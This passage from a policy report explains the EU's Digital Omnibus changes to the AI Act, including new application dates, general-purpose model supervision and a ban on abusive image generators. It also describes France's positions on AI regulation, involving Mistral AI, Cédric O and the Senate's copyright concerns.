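| | Original date | With the letter's two-year stop | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
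| AI safety component in a lift | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2029 | 2 August 2028 |
| New general-purpose model | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2025 |

The executives had asked for a 24-month pause. The recruitment firm got 16 months, the lift manufacturer got 12, and the model developer got none. The original Act already allowed an extra two years for models released before August 2025.

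The new law also narrows the term "safety component", which may help the lift manufacturer more than the extra year, because a safety component can make a product high-risk. According to the law's preamble, an AI system does not perform a safety function if it serves only to assist users, improve performance or add convenience. A system that detects a person standing between closing doors is still a safety component, but one that only decides which lift to send to which floor should fall outside the high-risk rules altogether, as long as a fault in it would not endanger anyone. The Commission can also limit particular requirements of the AI Act for products whose own safety legislation gives equivalent protection.

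Other changes affect many more companies. The original Act required organisations that provide or use AI to ensure their staff understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding instead. Companies that have just outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business keep some of the reliefs for smaller firms. So the executives got some of the simplification they wanted, as well as part of the delay.

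### What changed for general-purpose models

The new law does not postpone the duties of general-purpose model providers or the Commission's power to fine them. It also keeps the threshold of 10^25 operations, which CCIA had called outdated.

The main change concerns supervision. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359) including artificial intelligence authority governance* (2026) notes that the law clarifies the AI Office's exclusive competence. In general, if a company builds an application on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, the Office supervises both. If another firm builds a hiring tool on OpenAI's model, a national authority supervises the tool. Large developers therefore have fewer regulators to deal with, but the Office, whose willingness to use its powers CeSIA had doubted, has more work.

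Developers also gained a legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as information on ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. The original Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. The new law extends it to other AI systems and models, but only in exceptional cases, when strictly necessary and with the same safeguards.

Parliament and the Council added a restriction that no company had asked for. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and it applies from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Under the law's preamble, developers may still build models that can generate realistic images. They may not offer a system intended to produce the banned material, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards.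 Suitable safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. The ban therefore covers general-purpose image generators as well as "undressing" apps.

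## What did the French government want from the AI Act?

The French government wanted a law that would not hold back the few European companies able to build large AI models, above all Mistral AI in Paris. It opposed binding rules for such models in 2023, backed the delay to the rules for high-risk AI systems in 2025 and sought a deeper revision of the Act in 2026. But it also pushed for a new ban, and the culture ministry and the Senate wanted stricter copyright rules for developers.

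### Piquard on the 109 billion euros

Piquard's February 2025 article clearly shows that one priority was to get data centres built in France. The United Arab Emirates had promised 30 to 50 billion euros for a single campus. Brookfield, a Canadian fund, had promised 20 billion by 2030 for a huge data centre in Cambrai and related infrastructure. Together, the two pledges make up 46% to 64% of the 109 billion. Macron stressed that the investors were not only foreign, and named Orange, Thales and Iliad. He also promoted French electricity, which is low-carbon thanks to nuclear power. He said the data centres would not take any electricity from households because France exports it.

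Piquard's news story does not mention regulation or the AI Act. The omission is weak evidence of the government's view of the law, since the story was about money and was written on the day of the announcement. The next day, Macron told the Paris summit that Europe would simplify its rules and had to "resynchronise" with the rest of the world. By then the French government had been trying to soften the Act for more than a year.

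### From opposing model rules to seeking deeper reform

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for binding duties on developers of "foundation models", then a common term for what the Act calls general-purpose models. That autumn France, Germany and Italy opposed these duties and wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties.

Fourteen AI specialists objected in Le Monde on 27 November 2023. Their appeal, *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle* (Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe, 2023), defended Parliament's version, which required documentation and tests by independent experts, before release and regularly afterwards. Yoshua Bengio later helped draft the code of practice, but in 2023 he and the other signatories thought a voluntary code was far too uncertain to replace law.

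Much of the appeal was about French industry. If a carmaker builds a driving assistant on another company's model and the law regulates only finished products, the carmaker has to answer for flaws in a model it did not design and cannot fully inspect. Bengio and colleagues considered this unfair, and bad for companies in aeronautics, health and energy, whose success depends on reliability. This was a strong reply to the government, because far more French companies use large models than build them. The signatories also predicted that compliance would give European developers a competitive advantage by marking them as trustworthy, but they gave no evidence for that.

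The December 2023 deal kept the idea of a code but backed it with binding duties for these models. Its lighter rules for open-source developers suited Mistral, which publishes many of its models. Days after the deal, Macron warned that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce or invent, but France still approved the final text.

Two years later, Germany still sided with France. Armangau and Genovese (2025), in *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules*, report that at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025, the day before the Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus, ministers from both countries supported postponing the high-risk rules. "The AI Act now comes with too many uncertainties," said Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs. She added that the United States and China were leading the race and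 that Europe could not risk hindering its companies.

Uncertainty is a reason to wait until the standards are ready, but the race with the United States and China is a reason for looser rules at any time, because a sixteen-month delay would hardly close the gap. Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, openly questioned the Act's approach, which requires safety to come first for high-risk systems. "Let's first build the products," he said, and then take their safety very seriously.

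*France seeks to split AI Act delay from changes* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the French government looked for allies to separate the AI Act delay from the other amendments. The delay had to become law before 2 August, so anything in the same bill had to move just as fast. A separate bill for the other amendments would have given governments time to negotiate more far-reaching changes. Other countries doubted that this was the best approach, and the final law kept the delay and the amendments together.

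In the negotiations that followed, France did not always ask for less regulation. *L'omnibus numérique européen* (Morin-Desailly and Daniel, 2026), a report for the French Senate, describes several of France's positions.

| What France wanted | What the negotiators agreed |
|---|---|
| Fixed dates for the high-risk duties | Fixed dates |
| No delay to the marking of AI-generated content | A delay to 2 December 2026 |
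| A ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of people without their consent | A ban on both |
| Closer study before product laws, such as those for toys and medical devices, took priority over the Act | Priority for the machinery law only |

The two senators believed the negotiators had dropped the ban on child sexual abuse material, but they wrote before the text was public, and the final law includes the ban.

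### Why would Europe need its own AI companies?

Ministers presented Mistral as proof that France could compete. In March 2024 a member of the government told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, that France had no companies as well funded as Microsoft, Google or Amazon, but that its mathematicians and computer scientists had built some of the world's best-ranked models.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, set out the economic argument under oath in May 2026, before a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he said that Mistral's use of AI cost the equivalent of 10% of its payroll. If all of Europe reached that level in three or four years, it would spend about a trillion euros a year. Importing the technology, he argued, would add that sum to the trade deficit and pay for research elsewhere. He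 added that a foreign supplier could cut off access, including to armies, and that a country that imports all its digital services has nothing to bargain with.

The trillion is a rough extrapolation from Mistral, which makes AI and, as Mensch conceded, adopts it faster than others. He also had an interest in the conclusion, since he wanted public bodies to buy more from European suppliers. But the worry about dependence is not based on that figure.

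Mensch's numbers also raise a problem for Macron's investment plan. He said electricity makes up about 10% of the cost of producing AI output. If France supplies the power and foreign companies own the rest, about 90% of the value goes abroad. Mistral presented its planned data centre in Essonne as a way to stay independent, but the two largest pledges in Piquard's article came from foreign investors.

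A need for European developers doesn't by itself justify loosening the AI Act. As Morin-Desailly and Daniel point out, the rules apply equally to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, so relaxing them helps those rivals too. There is a better argument for easing the rules on small companies, which have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork. The two senators accepted this argument and welcomed simpler documentation for smaller firms.

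It is also unclear how much regulation was holding companies back. France Digitale, an association of 2,000 technology companies and other members, told the senators that its members had not particularly expected new AI measures beyond the delay. Some had already started preparing to comply with the original Act. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who co-founded Mistral, told the parliamentary inquiry that the first obstacle to European sovereignty was money.

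### Mistral and Cédric O

O's career made Mistral's lobbying controversial. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026) gives the dates:

- May 2017 to March 2019: adviser on the digital economy to the president and the prime minister
- March 2019 to May 2022: secretary of state for digital affairs
- April 2023: co-founder and shareholder of Mistral, through his consulting company
- April 2023 to February 2024: public affairs adviser to Mistral

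O was a minister when the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. When negotiators settled the rules for AI models in 2023, he was advising Mistral, which had a direct interest in them. Critics suspected that he had used his connections to turn Mistral's interest into France's position. The government and the company did hold similar views. France resisted binding rules for large models, and O recalled at the hearing that Mistral had voiced scepticism about them at the time. That does not show who persuaded whom, and Macron had wanted French technology champions long before Mistral existed.

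The criticism grew in February 2024, when Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a small investment in it. Mistral's supporters had presented the company as an alternative to the American giants.

At the hearing in May 2026, Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, suggested that O's position had changed with his job, and said that people do not speak in quite the same way for the state as for a company. O answered that his views had not changed "d'un iota" (one iota). He said the provisions he objected to had entered the text only in September 2023, long after he left the government.

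O's dates are roughly right for the rule based on computing power, which negotiators were discussing that autumn. They are wrong for model rules in general, because governments had added general-purpose systems to the text in November 2022 and Parliament had voted on foundation models in June 2023. Both steps came after his time as a minister, so he has a fair answer to the charge of switching sides. That answer doesn't resolve his conflict of interest, because he held shares in Mistral while advising it on public affairs, and even a sincere opinion could have made him money.

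O's main objection to the Act was that it regulates a technology instead of its uses. Borrowing an example from the engineer Luc Julia, he said the law forbids hitting people with hammers but does not regulate hammers themselves. Chatelain replied that a hammer does not decide where to strike. In O's view, it makes no sense to apply the same rules to a powerful model whether it is used to study clouds for the weather service or to make products for children.

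O had a point about computing power, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know all its future uses. He also overstated the burden when he said that developers above the threshold must seek authorisation, whereas the Act requires them to notify the Commission. When Chatelain asked him which articles caused problems, he could not remember.

O wanted stricter rules for high-risk systems than the government he had served did. He regretted the delay that France had supported, especially for products used by children. His new company sells educational AI to parents, and he acknowledged that such rules would not help his business.

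Mensch was milder about the law after the negotiations, when Le Monde published his view that the final Act was manageable. This need not contradict Mistral's earlier alarm, because the final rules were lighter than the version Parliament had passed. In May 2026, Mensch still listed heavier regulation and a fragmented market among Europe's disadvantages.

By then Mistral had 1,000 employees and a valuation of 12 billion euros, and Chatelain told O she was delighted that the Act had not stopped it from growing. O replied that Mistral existed before the Act and that the real question was whether anyone could have founded it afterwards. Mistral's growth is poor evidence for either argument, since the Act's duties for AI models had applied for only nine months and the Commission could not yet impose fines.

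A month later, Mensch said that Mistral's competitors OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation to stop others from catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). Critics saw the same kind of self-interest in Mistral. Large companies can bear compliance costs more easily, but a commercial motive would discredit Mistral's opposition to regulation as much as its competitors' support for it.

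### The culture ministry and the Senate wanted more protection

France also has large publishing, music and film industries, whose works AI developers want as training data. Defenders of these industries did not accept that supporting a French AI champion justified weaker copyright protection. In May 2025 the Senate's European affairs committee wrote that technological sovereignty "should not be taken as an endorsement of the plundering of data".

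That sentence comes from the Sénat's *Political Opinion on the General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), which criticised the code's third draft. The senators rejected "reasonable efforts" as a standard for copyright. They also doubted that robots.txt files protect anyone, because such a file states a website owner's wishes but does not block a crawler. They demanded that the public summary of training data list the web addresses developers had collected, with dates. They argued that this would not reveal trade secrets because, in their view, the law protects algorithms as trade secrets but not data.

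The European Commission replied on 18 August 2025, after it had published the code. It wrote that it had passed the opinion to the drafters and that the code was a compromise. It added that rights holders could still sue under copyright law, even if a developer had signed the code. On the summary, the Commission said it had to balance creators' rights against trade secrets. Its template asks for only the most-used domain names, so the senators did not get the list they had asked for.

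The Commission also reminded the senators that France had been closely involved in preparing the code and, like every member state, had been able to comment when national representatives assessed it. The Senate's complaint therefore also concerned the French government.

Rachida Dati, then culture minister, treated the same code as a success. In a statement after the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, the Ministère de la Culture said it had ensured that the code fully included French positions on copyright. Its two examples were that the code does not replace copyright law and that it forbids training on pirate sites. But no voluntary code could have replaced the law, and the commitment on piracy covers only sites that courts or authorities have identified. Dati also said that any use of a protected work requires permission and payment. EU law is less strict because it has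 an exception for data mining.

Besides relying on the code, Dati worked with the minister for AI to start talks between cultural industries and AI developers about how to pay creators. She expected the conclusions in November 2025.

In their May 2026 report, senators Morin-Desailly and Daniel regretted that the Digital Omnibus on AI did nothing about copyright. They accepted the delay as necessary but saw signs of "capture du régulateur", meaning that the industry had gained too much influence over its regulators. They also criticised the Commission for proposing changes to a two-year-old law without an impact assessment. Like the French government, which had sought more time in January to make more changes, the senators disliked the haste, but they concluded that the bill should make fewer changes.

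The senators also wanted tighter limits on the use of sensitive personal data to correct bias, and targets for reducing AI's energy use. Like the CNIL, the French data protection authority, they worried about giving the AI Office exclusive powers, because national authorities could not step in if the Office chose not to investigate a company. They preferred a rule under which national authorities give up a case only when the Office wants it.

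On copyright, the Senate acted on its own, adopting a bill on 8 April 2026 that would presume in a dispute that an AI developer had used protected works unless the developer proved otherwise. This would help writers who suspect that a model was trained on their books but cannot see the training data. The Conseil d'État, which advises the government and parliament on legislation, had given a favourable opinion. The bill still needed the Assemblée nationale's approval. It was on the agenda for 19 November 2026, a day reserved for the Socialist group's proposals, but the deputies ran out of time before reaching it, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée à l'Assemblée* (2026).
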